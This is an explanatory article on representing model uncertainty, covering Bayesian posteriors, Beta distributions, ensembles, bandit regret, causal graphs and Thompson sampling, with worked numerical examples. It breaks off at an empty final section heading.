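# Representing Model Uncertainty with Posterior Distributions and Model Ensembles, from Thompson Sampling to Causal Models

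## What it means to be uncertain about a model

A decision maker faces model uncertainty when they do not know which description of how actions lead to outcomes is correct. Examples include a doctor choosing between two drugs and a website operator choosing which advertisement to display. Decision makers commonly estimate one model from the data and act as if it were true. They can instead keep many candidate models, either as a probability distribution over them or as a finite collection of separately fitted models, and consider how much the models differ when choosing an action. An early example is Thompson sampling, introduced in 1933, which draws a single model at random from such a distribution and acts on it.

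### Two coins

A gambler has watched a hundred tosses of a fair coin, about half of them heads. A second coin may favour either side, and nobody has tossed it. With no reason to expect one side more than the other, the gambler gives heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses this example to explain the philosopher James Joyce's distinction between the balance of evidence and its weight. The evidence is evenly balanced for both coins, but its weight, meaning the amount of evidence, is considerable for the first and zero for the second.

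The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that however long we watch a fair coin being tossed, we never become more or less than 50% certain that the next toss will be heads. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the outcome that would remain if we knew the correct model. A coin of unknown bias adds epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce. We would learn a good deal about that coin's bias from a few dozen tosses.

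Epistemic uncertainty need not involve chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A reader may be as unsure about this as about a coin toss, but can look the word up in a dictionary. The line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is also not fixed. A die roll counts as random only while nobody measures the die's spin, speed and angle. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that if every relevant physical quantity is known, the process becomes deterministic and no aleatoric uncertainty remains.

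### Bayes' rule, and splitting the uncertainty in two

Learning about the second coin takes a rule for revising beliefs. Let $m$ stand for a candidate model and $D$ for the data. The prior $p(m)$ is the probability of the model before the data arrive. The likelihood $p(D\mid m)$ is the probability of seeing those data if the model is true. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of the model once the data are in:

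$$p(m\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid m)\,p(m)}{\sum_{m'}p(D\mid m')\,p(m')}.$$

Suppose the second coin's chance of heads is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, with prior probability one third each. It comes up heads. The likelihoods are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so the posterior probabilities are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the chance of heads on the next toss rises from 0.5 to 7/12, about 0.58. A second head takes it to 9/14, about 0.64. For the fair coin the prior puts everything on 0.5, and no run of heads can shift it. (The same arithmetic has a less comfortable side. A model with prior probability zero keeps probability zero whatever happens.)

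The two kinds of uncertainty can also be put into numbers. Write $\theta$ for the unknown chance of heads and score the next toss $Y$ as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]+\operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term on the right averages the randomness that each candidate model attributes to the coin. The second measures how far the candidates disagree. Four beliefs that all give heads a probability of 0.5, and so the same total variance of 0.25, divide it quite differently:

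| Belief about the chance of heads | Average randomness | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, equally likely | 0.208 | 0.042 |
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Two heads or two tails, equally likely | 0 | 0.250 |

In the last row, a single toss removes all the uncertainty. Machine-learning papers more often make the same split with entropy, a logarithmic measure of unpredictability, than with variance. The disagreement term is then the mutual information between the outcome and the model, which is the expected drop in uncertainty about the outcome from learning which model is true. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) argues that the choice between variance and entropy follows from the loss the decision maker faces. Squared error leads to variance, and a logarithmic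 penalty on probability forecasts leads to entropy.

Bickford Smith and colleagues otherwise object to the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" altogether. Researchers have used "epistemic" to describe densities, information and variances, and two words are too few for so many meanings. They also argue that the current disagreement among models is only an estimate, possibly a very bad one, of how much uncertainty further data will remove.

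*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that more of the same kind of data may not reduce epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a machine has two settings. At setting 0 it produces fair coin flips. At setting 1 it produces the same hidden bit every time, and that bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All the data come from setting 0, and we want to predict the output at setting 1. Mutual information classifies this uncertainty as entirely epistemic, yet a million more observations at setting 0 would not reduce it, while one observation at setting 1 would eliminate it. Describing epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data could reduce is therefore correct only if the data may come from new conditions.

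Collecting more data, of any sort, does not always reduce uncertainty. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) reports an experiment on a classification problem where the true boundary between the classes is curved. A model that could draw only straight boundaries stayed more uncertain than it should have been, however many examples it received. The excess uncertainty could have been mistaken for noise in the data, but it disappeared when a sufficiently wide neural network replaced the model. The paper concludes that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a stated resource, such as data, computing time or a richer family of models. Defenders of the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty accept something close to this, and it seems the right way to keep using the two terms.

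### Bandits and regret

Many people care which kind of uncertainty lies behind a probability, although a gambler who maximises expected winnings should be indifferent between the two coins for one bet on heads. In an example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, and also prefer a bet on "not red" to a bet on "not blue". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, no single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. Whether such choices are reasonable is in dispute.

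When there is a second bet to come, even a gambler who cares only about expected winnings has a reason to prefer the unknown coin, the one with three possible biases. If each head pays 1 and the gambler chooses a coin for each of two tosses, choosing the fair coin both times yields 1 on average. Starting with the unknown coin yields an expected 0.5 on the first toss. After a head, the gambler keeps that coin, for an expected 7/12 on the second toss. After a tail, the gambler switches to the fair coin, for an expected 1/2. The expected total is 25/24, which exceeds 1 only because the gambler can use the first result to choose the second coin.

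In a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, a decision maker chooses one of $K$ actions, or arms, in each round and sees only the reward from that arm. Each arm has its own unknown distribution of rewards. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of banner advertisements on a website, where each banner is an arm, each visitor is a round, and a click is a reward of 1. The decision maker should choose promising arms more often, but can learn about an arm's rewards only by trying it.

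Researchers judge a strategy for such problems by its regret, the reward lost compared with always taking the action that is in fact best. Let $\mu_i$ be the mean reward of arm $i$, $\mu^*$ the largest of these means, and $I_t$ the arm chosen in round $t$. The version in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), where its full name is pseudo-regret, is

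$$\overline{R}_n=n\mu^*-\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mu_{I_t}.$$

Equivalently, regret is the sum over arms of the shortfall $\mu^*-\mu_i$ times the expected number of pulls of arm $i$. The formula uses mean rewards rather than observed rewards, so luck within a round does not count for or against the strategy. The decision maker cannot compute regret without knowing $\mu^*$, but analysts can study how fast it grows with the number of rounds. If a strategy settles on the wrong arm, its regret grows by the same amount in every later round.

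### States, causes and two ways of not knowing

Unlike pulling a bandit's arm, many actions change the situation the decision maker faces next. The standard description of such problems is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ afterwards. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. Russo and colleagues describe a commuter who does not know the average travel time on each road; here the states are intersections, the actions are the roads leading out of them, and the reward is minus the travel time. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The state-action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. A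 bandit is the special case with one state. In the general case, a decision maker may not know the rewards, may not know the transition probabilities, or may know neither.

A causal graph describes the same link between action and outcome in another way. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation $P(Y\mid do(X=x))$ for the distribution of $Y$ when we set $X$ to $x$ ourselves, as distinct from $P(Y\mid X=x)$, its distribution among cases where we see that $X$ equals $x$. For example, a low barometer reading is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. In the graph, setting a variable cuts every arrow that points into it, because its usual causes no longer determine it.

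Invented medical records show how much can hang on this. Half the patients have high blood pressure. Of those, 80% took a drug; of the rest, 20% did. Among patients with high blood pressure 50% recover with the drug and 30% without it, and among the others 90% and 80%. Overall, 58% of those who took the drug recovered and 70% of those who did not. Suppose the graph has an arrow from blood pressure to the drug, because doctors prescribed it mainly to patients whose pressure was already high. Then the comparison of 58 with 70 misleads, and the effect of setting the treatment comes from averaging over blood pressure $z$ as it occurs in all patients:

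$$P(Y\mid do(X=x))=\sum_z P(Y\mid X=x,z)\,P(z).$$

That gives 70% recovery if everybody takes the drug and 55% if nobody does. The drug helps.

Suppose nobody recorded whether the nurses measured blood pressure before or after the first dose. The arrow might then run the other way, with the drug raising blood pressure. In that case nothing in the graph influences who takes the drug, so seeing and setting give the same figures, 58% with the drug and 70% without, and the drug is harmful. Both graphs fit the records perfectly, so more records of the same kind cannot distinguish them, but a trial that assigned the drug at random could. This is the same problem as Young's two-setting machine.

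Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which variables cause which. A doctor who knew that the first graph was right, but had only forty patients from whom to estimate the recovery rates, would instead face parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the numbers on the arrows. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reserve "model uncertainty" for doubt about the right type of model and use "approximation uncertainty" for doubt about which model of that type is best. A broader sense of "model uncertainty" that covers both unknown numbers and unknown structure is more useful to someone who has to act, because either can lead them to choose the wrong action.

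### Distributions, ensembles and the trouble with one estimate

There are two main ways to represent several possible models at once. A posterior distribution gives every model in a family a probability, as in the example of the three biases. For a chance that may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the usual choice is a Beta distribution. An ensemble is a finite set of models fitted to the same problem in different ways, for instance to reshuffled data or from different random starting points. Users take agreement among the members as a sign that the prediction is well supported, and disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

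An ensemble can give nearly the same result as the exact posterior. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) compares 100 versions of a simple two-parameter model drawn from the exact posterior with 100 versions refitted to randomly reweighted copies of the data. The two sets of curves looked very similar and gave matching estimates of epistemic uncertainty. This is an easy case because the model has few parameters and the right form. Ensembles are attractive mostly in hard cases, where nobody can compute the posterior, and there the similarity would have to be justified separately.

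Some philosophers go further and drop the probabilities over models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes belief as a "credal committee", a set of unweighted probability functions. The fair coin then gets the single value 0.5, while the untossed coin gets the whole interval from 0 to 1.

Posterior distributions and model ensembles represent how uncertain an estimate is, which a single best estimate leaves out. Russo and colleagues consider three arms after some experience. The first has paid off 600 times in 1,000 pulls, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in 5. The second and third have the same estimated success rate, 0.4, but the standard error, the typical distance between an estimated rate and the true rate, is about 0.015 for the second and about 0.22 for the third. The second arm is therefore extremely unlikely to be better than the first, while the third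 could easily be. If the third arm's true rate were 0.7, always pulling the first would give up about 100 successes in every thousand rounds. A rule that always picks the arm with the highest estimate would almost certainly never discover this, because it would keep pulling the first arm and learn nothing more about the third.

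## A Beta distribution as a belief about one action

Take the arm that paid off twice in five pulls, and let a Beta distribution describe the belief about its success rate $\theta$. The distribution has two positive parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the density

$$p(\theta)=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\alpha)\,\Gamma(\beta)}\;\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}.$$

The gamma function $\Gamma$, which extends the factorial beyond whole numbers, is there only to make the area under the curve equal 1. The mean and variance are

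$$\mathbb{E}[\theta]=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\theta)=\frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)}.$$

For a given mean, a larger $\alpha+\beta$ makes the curve narrower. When $\alpha=\beta=1$, both exponents are zero and the curve is flat, so Beta(1,1) is the uniform distribution.

### From Bayes' rule to counting

Suppose the belief is Beta($\alpha,\beta$) and the next pull gives a reward $r$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the rate is $\theta$, a success has probability $\theta$ and a failure $1-\theta$, and the expression $\theta^{r}(1-\theta)^{1-r}$ covers both. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this likelihood:

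$$p(\theta\mid r)\;\propto\;\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}\times\theta^{r}(1-\theta)^{1-r}=\theta^{(\alpha+r)-1}(1-\theta)^{(\beta+1-r)-1}.$$

The result is another Beta curve. A success adds one to $\alpha$ and a failure adds one to $\beta$. Statisticians call a prior conjugate when, as here, the posterior stays in the same family. Starting from the uniform prior, the five pulls might go like this:

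| Pull | Belief | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Beta(1,1) | 0.500 | 0.289 |
| Success | Beta(2,1) | 0.667 | 0.236 |
| Failure | Beta(2,2) | 0.500 | 0.224 |
| Failure | Beta(2,3) | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Success | Beta(3,3) | 0.500 | 0.189 |
| Failure | Beta(3,4) | 0.429 | 0.175 |

Any other order of two successes and three failures also ends at Beta(3,4). Under this belief, the probability that the arm's rate exceeds 0.6, the estimated rate of the best-looking arm, is about 0.18. The standard deviation fell at every step here, but an unexpected result can raise it. For example, a single success changes Beta(1,100) to Beta(2,100) and raises the standard deviation from 0.0098 to 0.0137.

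The prior acts like successes and failures already on record, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are commonly called pseudo-counts, as Russo and colleagues mention. An urn that starts with $\alpha$ red balls and $\beta$ black ones works the same way if each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. Red and black draws then have exactly the probabilities that a Beta($\alpha,\beta$) belief gives to successes and failures. The uniform prior corresponds to starting with one ball of each colour, so the mean after two successes in five pulls is 3/7, not 2/5.

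The update also does not depend on how the decision maker chose the arm. *Bayesian Bandits*, a set of lecture slides from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, shows that the probability of choosing the arm appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule and cancels, because the choice depended only on past data. This condition fails if a doctor uses blood pressure to decide which patients get a drug but leaves the blood pressure out of the records.

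### Why the spread is not idle

As with the two coins, a gambler with one bet to place on this arm needs only the mean, 3/7. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that averaging over the curve removes the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, a paper that dates from 1987, built a general objection on the same fact. Let $q_i$ be the probability that $P_i$ is the correct distribution over outcomes $w$, and let $U(a,w)$ be the value of action $a$ when $w$ occurs. The expected value of $a$ is

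$$\sum_i q_i\sum_w P_i(w)\,U(a,w)=\sum_w\Big(\sum_i q_iP_i(w)\Big)U(a,w).$$

The bracketed term on the right is a single ordinary probability for each outcome, and an opponent could exploit anyone who bet at other odds. Kyburg concluded that probabilities of probabilities add nothing conceptually to a decision.

The algebra is correct, but a good deal depends on what counts as an outcome. If $w$ is the result of the next pull, the mean settles everything. If $w$ is the result of the next two pulls, the probability of two successes is $\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]$, which equals the squared mean plus the variance. Compare a uniform belief with one that has the weight of a hundred pseudo-counts:

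| Prediction | Beta(1,1) | Beta(50,50) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the next pull | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Another success after that one | 0.667 | 0.505 |
| Two successes in a row | 0.333 | 0.252 |
| Ten successes in a row | 0.091 | 0.0015 |

At a price of 0.30, one of the two believers should buy a ticket that pays 1 if the next two pulls succeed, and the other should refuse it.

Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, also from 1987, agrees that a single bet cannot reveal the difference. On Pearl's account, being unsure of a probability means that further evidence would change it a lot. For example, a defective machine might produce coins of which 49% are two-headed, 49% are two-tailed and 2% are fair. Before the first toss of one of these coins, the probability of heads is 0.5. After one head and one tail, the probability is still 0.5, but there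 is no doubt left about the coin, because it must be fair.

EA Forum's *Credal resilience* calls this stability resilience and defines it by how much we expect a probability to change in response to new evidence. One of Pearl's examples poses a problem for that definition. A specialist puts a patient's chance of gastric cancer at 10% and would normally ask more questions before acting. If the patient refuses to answer any, no further evidence will come and the 10% will not change, but the refusal does not make the estimate better founded. How well founded it is depends on the range of conditions the patient might have, whether or not anyone will observe them, and a posterior describes that range directly.

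Joint predictions, which cover several outcomes together, can matter even for a single decision. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a service that recommends two films out of four to a viewer of unknown taste, hoping that the viewer will enjoy at least one. Two of the films appeal to opposite types of viewer. Each delights one type and bores the other, so each has a 0.5 chance of pleasing this viewer. The other two films each have a 0.62 chance. Ranking the films individually selects the two with the 0.62 chance, which leaves a chance of more than 10% that the viewer likes neither. Recommending the two films with opposite appeal makes it almost certain that the viewer will enjoy one of them.

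In a bandit the loss can be larger. Wen and colleagues describe $K$ arms, of which all but one are known to pay off half the time. The remaining arm pays either always or never, with equal probability, and one pull shows which. But a decision maker who has only a separate prediction for each arm, always 0.5, cannot tell which arm to test and needs a number of rounds proportional to $K$ to find it.

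They also prove a result about forecasters who are scored only on the next outcome. A forecaster who keeps a running summary, without going back over all the data each time, can stay close to the best possible score only if the summary retains nearly all the information in the data about the joint future. The table shows why. From a mean of 0.5 alone, nobody can work out whether a success should raise it to 0.667 or to 0.505. (*The Neural Testbed* (2021) accordingly scores neural networks on ten predictions at a time as well as on one.)

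### When a belief about a sequence is a belief about a chance

Kyburg's formula can cover all of these examples if $w$ stands for a whole sequence of outcomes. A single ordinary distribution over sequences then replaces the curve over $\theta$. The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti asked when we can go the other way and treat someone who has beliefs only about observable results as having a belief about an unknown chance.

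The condition is exchangeability. A belief is exchangeable if the probability of any finite string of successes and failures depends only on how many there are of each and not on their order. De Finetti's theorem, which lecture notes from IISc, the Indian Institute of Science, date to 1931, covers infinite sequences of yes-or-no outcomes. Such a belief is exchangeable if and only if there is a distribution $F$ on the interval from 0 to 1 with

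$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int_0^1\theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}\,dF(\theta),\qquad s=x_1+\dots+x_n,$$

for every $n$. The right-hand side describes a person who draws a rate $\theta$ from $F$ and then tosses a coin with that bias again and again. De Finetti denied that objective chances exist, and the theorem made it possible to do without them. Anyone who thinks order is irrelevant will bet as if there were a fixed unknown rate and a prior over it. In a 1974 preface, which Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)* quotes, de Finetti called the theorem "a bridge connecting this new approach with the old".

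It promises some distribution $F$, though not a Beta distribution. We choose the Beta for its flexibility and easy arithmetic.

The theorem is false for finite sequences, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *De Finetti theorem* states. If you draw both balls, without replacement, from an urn that holds one red and one black, red then black is as likely as black then red, so the belief is exchangeable, but two reds are impossible. No distribution over $\theta$ can reproduce this, because two reds could have probability zero only if $\theta$ were certainly 0, and then two blacks would be certain. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman bounded the error in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). They showed that the distribution of the first $k$ of $n$ exchangeable yes-or-no outcomes is within $4k/n$ of some mixture of coin-tossing experiments in variation distance, which measures how far two distributions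 differ. For the first ten of ten thousand website visitors, that bound is 0.004, which is small enough to ignore.

### Choosing the prior, and how long it matters

After $n$ pulls with observed success rate $\bar r$, the mean of the belief is a weighted average:

$$\frac{n_0}{n_0+n}\,m_0+\frac{n}{n_0+n}\,\bar r,\qquad n_0=\alpha+\beta,\quad m_0=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

The prior and the data carry equal weight when the number of pulls reaches $n_0$, which is 2 for Beta(1,1) and 100 for Beta(50,50).

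The uniform prior is a strange choice for banner advertisements because it gives a new advertisement an expected click rate of 50%, and it would take 98 showings without a click to lower that to 1%. Russo and colleagues recommend fitting a Beta distribution to the click rates of past advertisements with similar language, font and background. In their example the fit is Beta(1,100), which has a mean of about 1% and puts less than 1% probability on rates above 0.05. They also simulated three arms whose true rates came from Beta(1,50), Beta(1,100) and Beta(1,200). Thompson sampling learned more slowly and had higher regret with uniform priors than with those three distributions as priors.

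A confident prior does more harm than a weak one when it is centered far from the true rate. If the true rate is 1%, a decision maker who starts from Beta(50,50) needs about 4,800 pulls before the posterior mean falls to 2%. Enough data will always correct a Beta prior, because its density is positive between 0 and 1, whereas no amount of data can correct a prior that gives the truth probability zero. But in a bandit, a decision maker with a pessimistic prior about an action is less likely to choose it and collect the data that would correct the prior.

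Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, analysed how the prior affects Thompson sampling's regret in a special case where the true model has prior probability $p$. Over $T$ rounds, the worst-case regret grows like $\sqrt{T/p}$ for a poor prior (small $p$) and like $\sqrt{(1-p)T}$ for a good one ($p$ near 1). Dividing an already small $p$ by 100 therefore multiplies the worst-case regret by ten, though regret per round still shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

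*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) cautions against relying too heavily on that, since in other worst-case analyses the sensitivity grows with the square of the number of rounds. One such analysis, *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021), bounds the reward lost over $H$ rounds by $2H^2B\,\mathrm{TV}$, where $B$ is the largest possible gap between the arms' mean rewards and TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the right and wrong priors give to any event. With $B=1$ and a difference of 0.001, the loss over 100 rounds is at most 20. At 500 rounds the bound reaches 500, the most any strategy could lose, so it is uninformative over long horizons.

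### Rewards that are not yes or no

Many rewards are quantities, such as a travel time. Suppose each observation $r$ is normally distributed around an unknown mean $\mu$ with known variance $\sigma^2$, and the prior for $\mu$ is normal with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The posterior is normal too, with

$$v'=\Big(\frac1v+\frac1{\sigma^2}\Big)^{-1},\qquad m'=v'\Big(\frac{m}{v}+\frac{r}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

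The update weights each source of information by its precision, the inverse of its variance, so a prior with variance $v$ counts as much as $\sigma^2/v$ observations. For example, a commuter might expect a new route to take 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and know that single trips vary with a standard deviation of about 5. A first trip of 20 minutes then moves the estimate to 22 minutes and reduces its standard deviation to 4.5. Russo and colleagues apply the same update to the logarithm of travel time, which keeps the times positive, and centre the prior for each road on its length.

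The formula for $v'$ does not contain $r$. A first trip of 60 minutes would move the commuter's estimate to 54 and leave the same standard deviation of 4.5, although such a trip ought to raise doubts about how variable the route is. The remedy is to treat $\sigma^2$ as unknown as well. The normal-inverse-gamma prior gives $\sigma^2$ an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, whose mean is $b/(a-1)$ when $a>1$, and gives $\mu$ a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2/\kappa$. It is conjugate, and one observation changes the four numbers to

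$$\kappa'=\kappa+1,\quad m'=\frac{\kappa m+r}{\kappa+1},\quad a'=a+\tfrac12,\quad b'=b+\frac{\kappa\,(r-m)^2}{2(\kappa+1)}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is a pseudo-count for the mean, and a surprising reward enlarges $b$. The values $m=30$, $\kappa=0.25$, $a=2$ and $b=25$ match the commuter's earlier beliefs on average. With these values, the estimate is 22 with a standard deviation of 4.3 after the 20-minute trip, and 54 with a standard deviation of 7.8 after the 60-minute trip. Averaging over $\sigma^2$ turns the belief about $\mu$ into a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal.

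Poirier (2010) explains in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* that extensions of de Finetti's theorem yield mixtures of other familiar sampling distributions.

### What the representation assumes

Keeping a separate distribution for each arm assumes that a reward from one arm carries no information about another. Traffic violates this assumption because bad weather slows every road at once. Russo and colleagues simulated a commuter on a network where some delays affected every road and others affected half of them. Thompson sampling did substantially better with a joint normal posterior, which tracks how delays on different roads vary together, than with separate distributions that treated each road's delays as independent.

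The counts also assume that the success rate stays put. After 10,000 pulls a new result shifts the mean by at most one part in 10,000, so a belief that has grown this heavy will follow a changing rate very slowly. One repair is to forget all but the most recent pulls. Another, also in Russo and colleagues, shrinks both counts a little in every round and pulls them back towards fixed values $\bar\alpha$ and $\bar\beta$. When the decision maker pulls the arm,

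$$\alpha\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\alpha+\gamma\bar\alpha+r,\qquad \beta\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\beta+\gamma\bar\beta+1-r.$$

With $\gamma=0.01$ and $\bar\alpha=\bar\beta=1$, the total count levels off at 102, however long the arm is in use. If nobody pulls an arm, the belief about it drifts back towards uniform, so the uncertainty about it grows again.

Both assumptions can fail together. In *BALLAD*, Verma, Anand and Ranu (2026) treat four language models as arms in an automated search for better problem-solving programs, where each step asks one model to improve on earlier programs. One model's output becomes part of another's prompt, so the arms affect each other, and the scores drift as the programs improve. Their method shares credit for an improvement with the models whose earlier programs led to it, and discounts old results, rather than keeping a separate average for each model. It matched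 the best single model at up to 65.6% lower cost than always using the strongest one.

A wrong likelihood is harder to notice than a poor prior. Suppose a website records 100 visits and 50 clicks, but the visits came from only ten people, five who clicked every time and five who never did. The Beta update treats the visits as 100 independent results and gives a standard deviation of 0.05. Counting each person once would give 0.14. The effect of a poor prior fades as data accumulate, but here every repeat visit adds unwarranted confidence. The consequences are harder to trace when the belief also determines which data are collected next, and *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes the behaviour of Thompson sampling in that situation as still poorly understood.

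## Thompson sampling: choosing by a random draw from the posterior

A doctor with a Beta distribution for the success rate of each of two treatments still has to decide which one the next patient gets. Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood That One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, approached this decision through the probability, given the results so far, that one treatment has a higher success rate than the other. William Thompson worked in Yale's Department of Pathology and had patients in mind. If results come in slowly, a doctor who waits for a large trial to finish will meanwhile give many people the worse treatment. Thompson saw "no objection to the use of data, however meagre, as a guide to action" when people have to act before more data arrive (quoted in Jacko, 2019, *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*).

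Suppose treatment $i$ has had $r_i$ successes and $s_i$ failures in $n_i$ patients, and both priors are uniform. Thompson's exact answer, as *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) gives it, is

$$P(\theta_2>\theta_1\mid D)=\frac{\sum_{j=0}^{r_2}\binom{r_1+r_2-j}{r_1}\binom{s_1+s_2+1+j}{s_1}}{\binom{n_1+n_2+2}{n_1+1}},$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ things from $n$. If one patient in three recovers on treatment 1 and two in three recover on treatment 2, the formula gives 53/70, or about 0.76.

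In his 1933 paper, Thompson proposed fixing the fraction of patients who get each treatment until more evidence comes in, which is not quite the same as a random draw for each patient. The statistician Don Berry points this out in *Celebrating 70*, an interview by Stangl, Inoue and Irony (2012). The fraction would be the probability above, or some function of it. With a probability of 0.76, about 76 of the next 100 patients would get treatment 2. Thompson conceded that this was not the best possible method, but expected it to save many patients from the inferior treatment.

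Thompson extended the idea to several treatments in 1935, but researchers largely ignored it for most of the century. Herbert Robbins apparently did not know of Thompson's work when he formulated the bandit problem in 1952. Several researchers rediscovered the method independently. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025) attributes its revival to experiments by Steven Scott in 2010 and by Olivier Chapelle and Lihong Li in 2011, in which it often matched or beat the established alternatives. By 2017, according to Russo and colleagues, Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn and Netflix had used it.

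### The algorithm

For arms that pay 1 or 0, each round of Thompson sampling has four steps:

1. For every arm $i$, draw a success rate $\hat\theta_i$ at random from its current posterior, Beta($\alpha_i,\beta_i$).
2. Pull the arm with the largest drawn rate.
3. Observe the reward $r$.
4. Add $r$ to that arm's $\alpha$ and $1-r$ to its $\beta$, and leave the other arms' counts alone.

The same procedure works for other models. The decision maker draws one complete model from the posterior, takes the action that is best under it, and updates the posterior with the result. Russo and colleagues simulated a commuter on a road network with 184,756 possible routes. Each morning the commuter draws an average travel time for every road and takes the route with the shortest total time. An ordinary shortest-path algorithm finds that route without listing the others.

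The method chooses each arm with exactly the posterior probability that it is the best one. Let $A$ be the arm chosen and $A^*$ the arm that is in fact best. Given the data $D$, the drawn rates $\hat\theta$ have the same distribution as the decision maker's belief about the true rates $\theta$, so

$$\begin{aligned}P(A=i\mid D)&=P(\hat\theta_i=\max_j\hat\theta_j\mid D)\\&=P(\theta_i=\max_j\theta_j\mid D)=P(A^*=i\mid D).\end{aligned}$$

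Ties have probability zero under Beta distributions, so for two treatments the random draws produce Thompson's fractions on average, with no need to evaluate the formula.

*Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) classes Thompson sampling as a form of probability matching, which is a poor strategy when the probabilities are known. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who guesses "heads" at random on 70% of tosses is right 58% of the time, while someone who always guesses "heads" is right 70% of the time. In a bandit problem, the probabilities are unknown, and pulling an arm that seems worse can reveal that it is better.

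### Three arms, worked through

The three arms in the earlier example had 600 successes in 1,000 pulls, 400 in 1,000, and 2 in 5. With uniform priors, their posteriors are Beta(601,401), Beta(401,601) and Beta(3,4). Russo and colleagues report that Thompson sampling chooses the arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18.

The last figure is easy to check by hand. Arm 1's rate is almost certainly close to 0.6, so arm 3 wins roughly when a draw from Beta(3,4) exceeds 0.6. If we scatter six numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, the third smallest has a Beta(3,4) distribution. It exceeds 0.6 exactly when at most two of the six fall below 0.6, and each of them does so with probability 0.6. The chance is therefore

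$$0.4^6+6(0.6)(0.4)^5+15(0.6)^2(0.4)^4\approx 0.179.$$

(The November 2017 text of the tutorial prints Beta(4,6) for the third arm. That would give about 0.10, and it does not follow from two successes in five pulls and a uniform prior.)

Arm 2 has almost the same estimated rate as arm 3 but gets practically no pulls, because a thousand results have ruled it out as the best arm. Arm 3's share of pulls changes quickly with new results. One more success would raise it to 0.29, and one more failure would lower it to 0.10. If only three of its next ten pulls succeeded, its share would fall to 0.02.

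Russo and colleagues warn against the common mistake of drawing a reward for each arm instead of a success rate. The mistaken algorithm simulates one pull of each arm, a 1 or a 0, and chooses the arm with the highest result, breaking ties at random. With these posteriors, it would select the three arms with probabilities of about 0.43, 0.27 and 0.29. More data would not help much, since a simulated pull of an arm with a known rate of 0.4 still succeeds 40% of the time. The mistake adds aleatoric uncertainty to the choice, instead of using only epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as the counts grow.

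### What other rules would do

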